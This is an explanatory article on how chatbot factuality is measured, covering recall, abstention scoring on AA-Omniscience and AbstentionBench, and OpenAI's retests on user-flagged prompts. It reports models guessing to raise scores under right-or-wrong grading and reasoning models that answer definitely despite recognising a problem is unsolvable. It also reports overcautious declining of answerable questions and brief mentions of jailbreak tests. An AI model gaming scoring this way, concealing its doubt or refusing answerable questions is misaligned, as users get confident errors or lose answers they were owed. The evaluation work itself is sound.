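Recall also depends on who wrote the list. GPT-4o's recall was 77.1% on the FactBench prompts and 16.5% on the Reddit ones. Each Reddit list combines the answers of nearly three people on average, and a single reply is unlikely to include everything they thought of. A recall of 16.5% therefore doesn't mean an answer omitted five sixths of what the reader needed. Recall is more useful for comparing systems on the same prompts and lists, as a retest does.

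### Trivial and vital claims: VITALERRORS

Recall also has a weakness if every fact on the list counts the same, because it penalizes important and minor omissions equally. Suppose the person asking about Wenlow Bridge drives a 20-tonne lorry. Leaving out the 18-tonne limit, one of 16 needed facts, would lower the answer's coverage by about 6 points, the same as leaving out the year the bridge was built.

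In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured how badly this can mislead. For their test set, VITALERRORS, they had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then produce two altered versions of every answer, one without the most important information and one with that information wrong. When the question is which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the original answer says Apache. One altered version says Sioux, and the other describes his resistance to American and Mexican troops without naming the tribe.

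GPT-4o also labelled which facts were vital to each question. The table gives average scores for questions with a single answer, like the one about Geronimo.

| Measure | Original | Key information removed | Key information wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall, all facts | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
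| Recall, vital facts only | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Removing the key information did not lower FActScore, even though it cut about a quarter of the claims in the answers. Counting only vital claims made precision much more sensitive to a wrong answer, but it still could not detect a missing one, because precision scores only the claims that are present. Recall of vital facts was the only measure that fell sharply in both cases.

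The vital measures work better for comparing averages than for judging a single answer. Wanner and colleagues also tried flagging any answer that lacked at least one vital fact. This flagged 68% of the answers with key information removed, but also 54% of the originals. Some of the originals may have been incomplete. The list of vital facts could also be wrong, since GPT-4o wrote the answers, altered them, drew up the lists and graded the results. For open-ended requests such as a biography, the flag barely distinguished the altered answers (91% flagged) from the originals (87%), because people can reasonably disagree about which facts in a life are vital.

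### Examples and answer length: CitizenQuery-UK

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, set K for each question to the number of facts in its reference answer, which removes one objection to F1@K. Their CitizenQuery-UK has 22,066 questions about benefits, taxes and other public services. A language model wrote the questions and reference answers from pages on gov.uk, the British government's website.

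Eleven models answered the questions twice, first with a basic instruction and then with three example questions and answers added. Examples are a common way to get a model to copy a concise style. With them, six models wrote less, and five of those six scored lower. Of the six, Llama 3.1 8B changed the most, going from 8.4 more claims than the reference to 5.0 more, and its average F1@K fell from 0.84 to 0.80. Four of the five models that wrote more scored higher. Kimi K2, for example, went from 5.7 extra claims to 7.5, and its score rose from 0.75 to 0.80.

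Examples barely changed the average score across all 11 models, so the paper's summary that they lowered scores is too broad. The researchers tested the four ChatGPT models on only 500 questions each, and the changes in those models' scores could be due to chance. (The text names ChatGPT 5.2 as the model that wrote more and scored worse, but the results show it was o3.) The pattern is clearer among the other seven models, where each model's score moved in the same direction as the length of its answers.

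An answer's F1@K can be lower because it has too few supported claims or because it contains more errors. Majithia and colleagues do not report precision and recall separately, so readers cannot tell which is the cause. Their judge compares claims only with the reference answer, so it counts a true statement as unsupported if the reference omits it.

F1@K was adopted partly to stop a model from improving its score by repeating one correct fact, but the formula doesn't prevent that. If the reference has eight facts and an answer states one of them eight times in different words, then S = 8 and K = 8. Precision and recall are both 100%, so the answer gets a perfect score despite omitting seven facts. Such repetition may be rare, since a human check found few overlapping claims. Still, a tester with a reference answer can avoid the problem by checking whether the answer contains each reference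 fact, as FactRBench does.

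## Answering less often: AA-Omniscience and the scoring of abstention

A system that declines to answer more often makes fewer claims and so usually makes fewer errors, but its test score can rise or fall depending on how the test counts "I don't know". Many tests give that reply no more credit than a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of hard factual questions, treats the two differently, but its published hallucination rate is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong.

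### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing scores better on average than leaving a blank whenever p is above zero.

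The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A model that guesses like this on 365 unknown birthdays will get about one right by luck and the other 364 wrong. Under right-or-wrong scoring, it scores about one point more than a model that declines every question.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and expert knowledge. Nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The researchers doubt that extra hallucination tests will help much while the main leaderboards score answers this way.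 A version of the argument appeared in Nature in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Their remedy is to state a penalty in the prompt. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a mistake costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

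p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is one point for a threshold of 50% and nine points for 90%. (The paper gives two points for 75%, but the formula gives three.)

If the prompt does not state the penalty for wrong answers, a model's score depends partly on whether its usual level of caution suits the scoring rule. If the prompt does state it, the tester can change the threshold t and check whether the model declines more often as t rises. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B did so. Without a stated threshold, the model tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39%. With a one-point penalty, it would lose points on average on answers between 39% and 50% confidence, assuming its confidence matches how often it is right.

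A model can decline more often without declining at the right point, a distinction reflected in the title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). Training may help. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training a single model to adjust its behavior to the target in the prompt. It also notes that the formula's penalty grows without limit as t approaches 100%, which is a drawback when the formula is used as a training signal.

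### AA-Omniscience: four outcomes and two scores

AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program using GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or dropped ambiguous ones. The models answer from memory, without documents or search, so the test detects false answers rather than unsupported ones. The prompt tells them to say when they don't know, because that is better than answering wrongly.

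Another model then gives each reply one of four grades. The table shows replies to a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The reference answer is 24.8.

| Grade | Example reply | Points on the index | Place in the hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 | +1 | Left out |
| Partially correct | 25 | 0 | Denominator only |
| Incorrect | 28.0 | −1 | Numerator and denominator |
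| Not attempted | "I'm not certain of the exact value" | 0 | Denominator only |

With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the two scores are

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 50%, but the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. A model that followed the advice about wrong answers and declined at 70% confidence would score lower, on average, than if it had answered.

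The grades also leave some room for hedging. One of the grader's worked examples is an answer stating that the model does not know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as not attempted, so the answer receives no penalty even though it gives the reader two names, one of them wrong.

Artificial Analysis describes the hallucination rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have declined. This description implies that the model could have recognized that it did not know the answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer need not come from guessing, because models also repeat common misconceptions. The rate includes these errors without identifying their cause.

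### The same rate with a fifth of the errors

Suppose a tester puts the same 1,000 questions to a chatbot, a version told to decline when unsure, and a version with web search, and that none of the answers is partially correct.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Wrong ÷ answers given | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 44% | 10 |
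| Told to decline when unsure | 400 | 150 | 450 | 25% | 27% | 25 |
| With web search | 900 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 8% | 82 |

The original and the version with search have the same hallucination rate, although the original gives five times as many wrong answers. The original fails to answer 500 questions correctly and gives a wrong answer to 400 of them. The version with search fails on 100 and gives a wrong answer to 80. The rate is 80% for both because it is the share of these questions that get a wrong answer, regardless of how many there are.

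The hallucination rate can even rise when a model gives no more wrong answers than before. Suppose a model gives 500 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and abstains on 400 questions. If it learns the answers to 100 of the questions it used to decline, its hallucination rate goes from 100 in 500 (20%) to 100 in 400 (25%). A team that watched only this rate might reject the improvement, even though the index rises from 40 to 50.

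Whether the instruction to decline is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If the instruction changed nothing else, it made the model withhold 350 answers, of which 250 would have been wrong and 100 right. Accuracy falls from 50% to 40%. With a penalty of k points for each wrong answer, the total score is 500 − 400k without the instruction and 400 − 150k with it, so the instruction raises the score if k is above 0.4.

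Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future index could use a penalty of half a point. One of their concerns is that a model declining every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models they tested. With the smaller penalty, the instruction would raise the chatbot's score only from 30 to 32.5.

### Scores at launch and in November 2026

When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 was among the most accurate, answering 39% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% but was still an unreliable source of facts, because it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% wrongly.

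The gap between 26% and 81% also suggests that scoring incentives alone do not explain why models guess. Developers compete on many of the same right-or-wrong benchmarks, yet their models differ greatly in how readily they guess, so training choices evidently matter too.

Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader. Most models score lower on the new version, and the company warns against comparing scores across versions.

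Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, calls the index the "Net Score". Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has the highest score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrong, so the model answered about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, because it gave wrong answers to about 12 of every 21 questions it didn't get right.

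Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. On an earlier version of the page, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate at 1%. A model that knows few of the answers can achieve such a rate only by declining or partially answering nearly every question it can't get right.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, says Carbon is "hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions", which makes the figure sound like a share of all questions. The article also indicates that Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If so, its wrong answers were at most 4.2% of the other 55%, or 2.3% of all questions, about a fifth of Fable's share.

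Fable still ranks higher because it gives more correct answers and the penalty is only one point. With the nine-point penalty for a 90% threshold, Fable would score about −29 and Carbon at least 24 on the same answers. Fable might decline more often if the prompt stated that penalty, which is the behavior Kalai and colleagues want tests to measure.

Kalai and colleagues also wanted the main leaderboards to change, and Artificial Analysis has made part of that change. Its general Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate.

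### PageRecall: withholding unsupported answers

A system can also decline to answer when a check finds no support for its draft answer. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) tested this on a system that answers questions about machine-learning papers and cites the relevant pages. Claude Sonnet 5 both wrote the answers and audited them. The auditor saw only the question, the answer and the text of the cited pages, and was instructed to treat a claim as unsupported if those pages didn't state it, even if the claim was true.

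The results for 41 multiple-choice questions were as follows.

| Auditor's verdict | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 22 | 3 |
| Unsupported | 15 | 1 |

Unsupported answers were correct slightly more often than supported ones (94% against 88%), but the difference means little because only four answers were wrong in total. Among 26 free-form answers, supported ones were correct more often, 8 of 14 against 5 of 12. In this small sample, whether an answer was supported had little relation to whether it was correct.

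Withholding the 16 unsupported answers would cut multiple-choice accuracy from 37 in 41 (0.902) to 22 in 41 (0.537). Chauhan attributes this to the metric, which scores a blank and a wrong answer alike, and therefore used the audit only for reporting. Abstaining cannot raise the score under that metric, but the filter would also lower the score under a moderate penalty for errors. It would remove 15 correct answers to eliminate one wrong one, so with one point per correct answer, it would raise the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded 15 points. On the Omniscience Index, the score would fall from 80 to 46.

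Chauhan suggests that the model may have memorized some of the papers during training, which would let it answer correctly whatever page it cites. The system also reads whole papers, so it could take an answer from one page and cite another. Because the auditor receives only extracted text, it could miss evidence in a figure or equation. In the last two cases, it would be better for the operator to repair the citation or show the auditor the page image than to withhold the answer.

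### Answerable and unanswerable questions

AA-Omniscience includes only questions that have answers, but people also ask questions that have none. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which summarizes work by Kalai and colleagues, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions and labels each question by whether a good reply would abstain. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack a necessary detail. For example, a question might ask how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight.

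For mathematics and science, the researchers made pairs by copying an answerable problem and deleting everything before the final question. An invented example is a problem in which Wenlow Bridge carries 9,000 vehicles a day, a tenth of them lorries, and the final question is how many lorries cross in a week. The answer is 6,300. The copy contains only that question, so a model that gives a number has made up the missing facts. Both versions have the same subject and final question, so those can't explain a difference in how often the model declines to answer.

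AbstentionBench has two main measures of abstention:

abstention recall = unanswerable questions declined ÷ all unanswerable questions

abstention precision = unanswerable questions declined ÷ all questions declined

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models with extra training in reasoning had recall 24% lower on average than the models they were built from. Giving one of them more room to reason improved its accuracy, but its recall stayed the same or fell. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning, then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models show signs of recognizing that a problem is unsolvable but do not say so.

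Telling the models when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision. The judge was a small model that matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences are uncertain. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025. Gemini 4's low rates on AA-Omniscience show that newer models can decline far more readily when they lack a fact, but they don't show whether those models would notice that the dog's weight is missing.

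A prompt set needs both answerable and unanswerable questions because a system that declines everything gets a perfect score on unanswerable ones. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a test of 100 questions with no evidence supplied and a mixed test of 50 items. On the mixed test, an instruction to abstain reduced hallucination to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both models also declined 10% of the answerable items. The 100-question test could not detect this problem because abstaining is always correct on it.

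Precision alone is a poor measure of this problem because it depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a system declines 90% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. With 100 of each, 90 of the 100 questions it declines are unanswerable, so its precision is 90%. With 100 unanswerable and 900 answerable questions, its precision falls to 90 in 180, or 50%, although the system behaves the same way. Reporting the abstention rate for each kind of question is clearer.

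*I-CALM* (2026) also distinguishes questions that nobody could answer from those whose answer the model does not know. AbstentionBench counts declining the second kind as overcautious, whereas AA-Omniscience scores it higher than a wrong answer. To estimate how much of the caution is justified, a tester can rerun the answerable questions with an instruction to guess. If most of the guesses are wrong, the model was right to decline.

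Adding a grounding fix can also change which questions are answerable. AbstentionBench includes questions whose answers changed after the models' training data ended, and it counts abstaining as correct. Once a system has web search, it can look up the new answer, so declining becomes a failure. The notice about Wenlow Bridge does not name the designer, but another website might. These questions need new labels if a retest adds search. The question about the dog remains unanswerable until the user supplies its weight.

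## OpenAI's retests on prompts where users reported errors

OpenAI tests some of its new models on prompts from ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model. In March 2026, OpenAI said that on such prompts GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its answers were 18% less likely to contain any error. These figures don't measure unsupported claims. An advantage over most benchmarks is that the prompts come from real use. But choosing prompts because an old model failed on them can make its successor look better than it is. The percentages are also hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the error rates behind them.

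### The published reductions

OpenAI has made similar comparisons for its Instant models, the fast models that most ChatGPT users get by default. It also tests these models on a second set of prompts, which cover subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The table combines the GPT-5.4 results with those that VentureBeat reported for GPT-5.3 Instant and those in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026).

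| New model | Compared with | Prompts | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Its predecessor | Medicine, law, finance | 26.8% with web search, 19.7% without |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Its predecessor | User feedback | 22.5% with web search |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Flagged by users | 33% for claims, 18% for answers |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Medicine, law, finance | 52.5% for claims |
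| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Flagged by users | 37.3% for claims |

For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, OpenAI measured whether an answer contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. If a user had flagged the wrong cost in the first answer about Wenlow Bridge, a new answer that corrected the cost but still wrongly blamed a lorry would fail the first measure and pass the second.

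OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the results in a chart but gives no percentages in the text, which reports only that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, with the largest gains at the lowest reasoning settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two cheaper models, includes the same test. The newest announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has headings for professional work, computer use and cybersecurity but none for factuality.

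A percentage circulated for Astra, but it seems to come from a different test. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an internal hallucination benchmark on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2% and Astra 4.2%. The Next Web (2026) reported this simply as a fall in the hallucination rate. However, the only hallucination test described in the announcement covers a model's claims about its own abilities. OpenAI also reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do, which matches the drop from 12.2% to 4.2%. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how often Astra gets facts such as dates or dosages wrong.

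### Why GPT-5.4's two figures differ

If an answer contains three false claims and a new model corrects two of them, the answer still contains an error. The share of false claims can therefore fall much faster than the share of answers with an error.

Suppose that false claims occur independently, at an average of m per answer, and that both models make the same number of claims. The chance that an answer contains at least one false claim is then about 1 − e^(−m), where e is about 2.718. (This approximates the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, when each claim is unlikely to be false, with m = np.) A model with 33% fewer false claims averages 0.67m per answer. For the share of answers with an error to fall by 18%,

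(1 − e^(−0.67m)) ÷ (1 − e^(−m)) = 0.82

Solving for the baseline gives about 1.5 false claims per answer. On these assumptions, the share of answers with an error would drop from about 79% to 65%. These percentages are only illustrative because OpenAI has not published the real ones. The next table shows how the same 33% cut in false claims would change the share from other baselines.

| False claims per answer, old model | Answers with an error, old model | Answers with an error, new model | Relative fall | Fall in percentage points |
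|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 6% | 32% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 28% | 28% | 11 |
| 1.55 | 79% | 65% | 18% | 14 |
| 3 | 95% | 87% | 9% | 8 |

The two relative figures are nearly equal when errors are rare, because few answers contain more than one. If errors are common, most answers still contain at least one after the improvement. The largest relative fall in this table, 32%, is also the smallest in percentage points.

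GPT-5.4's figures could reflect longer answers instead of a baseline of 1.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, GPT-5.4's answers averaged 3,311 characters and GPT-5.2's averaged 2,676. If the number of claims on the flagged prompts also grew by 24%, the number of false claims per answer would fall by only 17% (0.67 × 1.24 = 0.83). The share of answers with an error could then fall by about that much even if errors were rare to begin with.

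The errors may also cluster in some of the answers. Suppose the old and new models each give 100 answers, with the same total number of claims. The old model makes 60 false claims, in 22 of its answers, and the new model makes 40, in 18 of its answers. The false-claim rate then falls by 33% and the share of answers with an error falls by 18%, as OpenAI reported, but only 22% of the old model's answers contain an error, not 79%.

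### What a percentage reduction leaves out

Absolute rates are available for an earlier release, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduced in December 2025. Aigazine, a news site, attributes the following figures to that model's system card. To produce them, an AI grader with web access judged answers to thousands of prompts meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

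| | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Answers with a major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2 made 47% fewer incorrect claims than GPT-5.1 but only 27% fewer than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 made more of them than GPT-5 did. A company that compares each release only with the previous one can therefore report a large improvement that partly reverses an earlier decline. Readers need the rates for all three models to see this.

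How much a percentage reduction in errors helps a user depends on the starting error rate. At 0.8%, GPT-5.2 makes eight incorrect claims in every 1,000, and a 33% cut would remove fewer than three of them. If it got 20% of its claims wrong on a harder set of prompts, the same cut would remove 66 in every 1,000.

The illustration above would require about 20% of claims to be false. If errors are independent, GPT-5.2's two error rates on ordinary prompts imply seven or eight claims per answer, and 1.5 false claims per answer would be about 20% of them. That would be about 25 times the rate on ordinary prompts. The flagged prompts are certainly harder, but a gap that large is another reason to treat the 79% with caution.

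It is unclear what OpenAI's percentages for GPT-5.5 Instant measure. The announced 52.5% "fewer hallucinated claims" could be a fall in the number of false claims or in their share of all claims. The difference matters because the new model uses roughly 30% fewer words, according to DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant*, so it could make fewer false claims even if their share stayed the same.

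If the published figures are counts, and the number of claims on the test prompts also fell by 30%, the share of claims that were false would have fallen by 32% on the medical, legal and financial prompts (0.475 ÷ 0.70 = 0.68) but by only 10% on the flagged prompts (0.627 ÷ 0.70 = 0.90). Most of the announced 37.3% reduction on the flagged prompts would then come from shorter answers. Users would still read fewer false claims, but they might also get fewer true ones. Counting the correct claims per answer would help to check OpenAI's description of the answers as shorter "without losing substance".

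The 26.8% and 52.5% reductions in the two announcements can be combined only if OpenAI used the same prompts, grader and search settings both times, and the GPT-5.5 announcement doesn't specify whether the models could search the web. If the conditions did match, the overall reduction would be 65% (0.732 × 0.475 = 0.35), so GPT-5.5 Instant would make about a third as many false claims as the Instant model two releases earlier.

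### An 80% improvement with no change

Some flagged prompts, like some of those in FactBench, are probably in the set only because the model had bad luck on them.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of error on each prompt. On 1,000 prompts, it makes about 200 errors. If a tester reruns the same model on only the prompts it got wrong, it makes about 40 errors. Errors appear to have fallen by 80%, although the model has not changed. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more typical ones.

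Real prompts are not all equally hard, which makes the effect smaller. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 prompts defeat the model every time, and that it has a one-in-nine chance of error on each of the other 900. The first run again produces about 200 errors. On the second run, the model fails all 100 hard prompts but only about 11 of the others, so errors fall from 200 to 111, an apparent improvement of 44%. If q is the chance of an error on a given prompt, then

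expected error rate on the second run = average of q² ÷ average of q,

with both averages taken over all 1,000 prompts. The result is 20% in the first case and 56% in the second. The improvement disappears only if the model fails each prompt either always or never.

Comparing the new model with the old model's second run removes the false improvement. In the first example, a new model identical to the old one would also make about 40 errors.

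OpenAI does not specify in its GPT-5.4 announcement whether GPT-5.2 answered the prompts again. If OpenAI used the flagged answers as the baseline and every flag was right, every baseline answer would contain an error. An 18% fall would then leave errors in 82% of GPT-5.4's answers, and GPT-5.2 might have done as well on a second attempt. For Astra, OpenAI compares the two models at different reasoning settings, which suggests that both gave new answers.

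Rerunning the old model is especially important when the measure is whether an answer repeats the flagged error. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. If a user had flagged the first date, the second answer would have passed on this measure despite also being wrong. It would have failed on OpenAI's other measure, which counts any error.

### Prompts that favor the successor

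Rerunning the old model removes the effect of bad luck, but not of its consistent weaknesses. Suppose the old and new models are equally good. Each fails 200 of 1,000 prompts, the same ones on every run, and 100 prompts are on both models' lists of failures. On the 200 prompts that the old model fails, it will fail all 200 again, while the new model will fail only 100.

| Prompts | Errors by the old model | Errors by the new model |
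|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| The 200 that the old model fails | 200 | 100 |
| The 200 that the new model fails | 100 | 200 |

The new model makes half as many errors as the old one on the prompts that the old model fails, but the old model looks better by the same amount on the prompts that the new model fails. The first set of prompts captures all of the old model's weaknesses but only half of the new model's.

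The size of this bias depends on which models made the flagged errors. OpenAI took the prompts for Astra's test from conversations with "prior models", which it did not name. If nearly all the errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison would be biased against Sol. If they came from much older models, the comparison between Sol and Astra would be fairer. OpenAI also did not identify the models that made the flagged errors in GPT-5.4's test, so the same uncertainty applies there.

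OpenAI acknowledges this problem in another part of the Astra system card. It tested resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) using attacks that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Astra on these, and OpenAI calls the older models' lower scores "expected" because of how the attacks were designed. In the section on flagged errors, OpenAI warns only that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. It doesn't mention that the way it chose the prompts can also distort the difference between the models.

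### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI says that the flagged prompts come from real conversations with identifying details removed and that they are unusually prone to errors. It also names the two models it compared. For GPT-5.4, it gives results for both claims and answers, which the calculations above require. It does not give the number of prompts, the margin of error, either model's error rate or the identity of the grader.

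OpenAI disclosed more about its grading in the August 2025 GPT-5 system card. People who independently checked claims agreed with the grading model 75% of the time. OpenAI's researchers examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. The card also compared the number of correct claims per answer, a rough check on coverage. The announcements of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 Instant include neither an agreement rate nor a count of correct claims.

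OpenAI has been more careful about answer length on HealthBench, where it publishes the average length of answers and, in the Astra system card, adjusts the scores so that a model can't score higher simply by writing more. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians, Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 3,228. If the two models' answers were also about the same length on the flagged prompts, length would explain little of Astra's improvement there.

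OpenAI's description of the flagged-prompt test identifies the old model only as "GPT-5.6 Sol", which may refer to either of two versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, distinguishes a July version, which stayed in the coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work, from an August version, which went into ChatGPT's chat service. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the August version as "more reliable with facts", so a comparison of Astra with the July version could overstate what people using ordinary ChatGPT gained from the upgrade. The launch announcement specifies that its own benchmarks used the version in Codex and ChatGPT Work.

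Search could also affect the comparison on the flagged prompts. OpenAI's announcement does not say whether the models had search or whether they answered at the same time. For BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, OpenAI notes that it tested GPT-5.4 later than GPT-5.2, so the scores also reflect changes to its search system and to the web. OpenAI also blocked more websites in the later test to keep the model from finding the benchmark's answers.

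It is also unclear whether OpenAI had trained any of the new models on the flagged conversations. A model that had learned the corrections to reported errors could do well on those prompts without becoming more accurate on other questions. OpenAI has disclosed this kind of overlap before, noting in the GPT-5.4 system card that two tests of resistance to malicious instructions used the same data source as training and so don't show how the model would handle new attacks.

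### Why use flagged prompts at all

Google's best objection to Oumi's study of AI Overviews was that SimpleQA's questions do not resemble what people search for. OpenAI's flagged prompts are much less open to that objection. They come from conversations in which someone wanted an answer, and they include subjects and phrasings that a benchmark writer might not think of. Retesting them also shows whether a company has fixed the errors its customers complained about, which is useful even if the result doesn't apply to other prompts.

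Difficult prompts also reduce the number of answers a test needs. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting an 18% relative fall in the share of answers with an error, at the usual 5% significance level. If the old model's rate is 5.8%, as it was for major errors by GPT-5.2 on ordinary prompts, the test needs about 7,200 answers from each model. If the rate is 79%, it needs about 160 from each, few enough that people could check every answer by hand.

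Users can flag only the errors they notice, so the set will miss a plausible wrong date that nobody checks. It probably overrepresents topics that users already know well and underrepresents errors that fool people. Users will also flag some correct statements as errors.

OpenAI already has a method that could fill some of these gaps. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it took conversations that were broadly representative of recent GPT-5.2 use, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. It then published absolute estimates of how often GPT-5.4 would break its content rules or deceive users. For example, it estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, so about one in 2,100 would not.

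Checking facts in the same replies would be harder because the grader would have to research each claim. But the choice of conversations would not depend on which model had failed, so they could serve as controls for the flagged prompts. If the new model made 33% fewer false claims on the flagged prompts but no fewer on the representative ones, the improvement would be limited to the kinds of errors users had reported, or would come from how OpenAI chose the prompts.

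## Repeated audits by the BBC, the EBU and Full Fact

Broadcasters and fact-checkers who test chatbots from outside often don't know which version is answering, and a company can change it without telling them, whereas OpenAI can choose which of its models to test. But people read the answers in these outside audits, which they don't in most company tests. In February 2025 the BBC reported significant issues in 51% of chatbots' answers to questions about the news. In a second round, published that October with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, the BBC's figure was 37%. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, now asks chatbots the same questions every day.

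### The BBC's two rounds

In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions. It requested that they use BBC News sources where possible and lifted its usual block on their access to its website, Press Gazette reported. BBC journalists with expertise in each topic then rated the answers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) compares this round with the BBC's part of the later study.

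| | December 2024 | May and June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 30 shared with other broadcasters, plus the BBC's own |
| Answers rated | 362 | 237 |
| Reviewers | BBC journalists | BBC journalists |
| ChatGPT | Enterprise version, GPT-4o | Free version, GPT-4o |
| Copilot | Pro version | Free version |
| Gemini | Standard version, model not specified | Free version, 2.5 Flash |
| Perplexity | Pro version | Free version |
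| Answers with any significant issue | 51% | 37% |
| Significant issues with accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Significant issues with context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The request for BBC sources and the access to the BBC's website stayed the same. The criteria were similar, but the EBU notes small differences in method and in how it defined the main statistics.

The fall from 51% to 37% is about 3.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in inaccurate answers is only about 1.6 times its standard error and could be due to chance. Both multiples are probably too high, because all four assistants answered the same questions and may have done poorly on the same ones.

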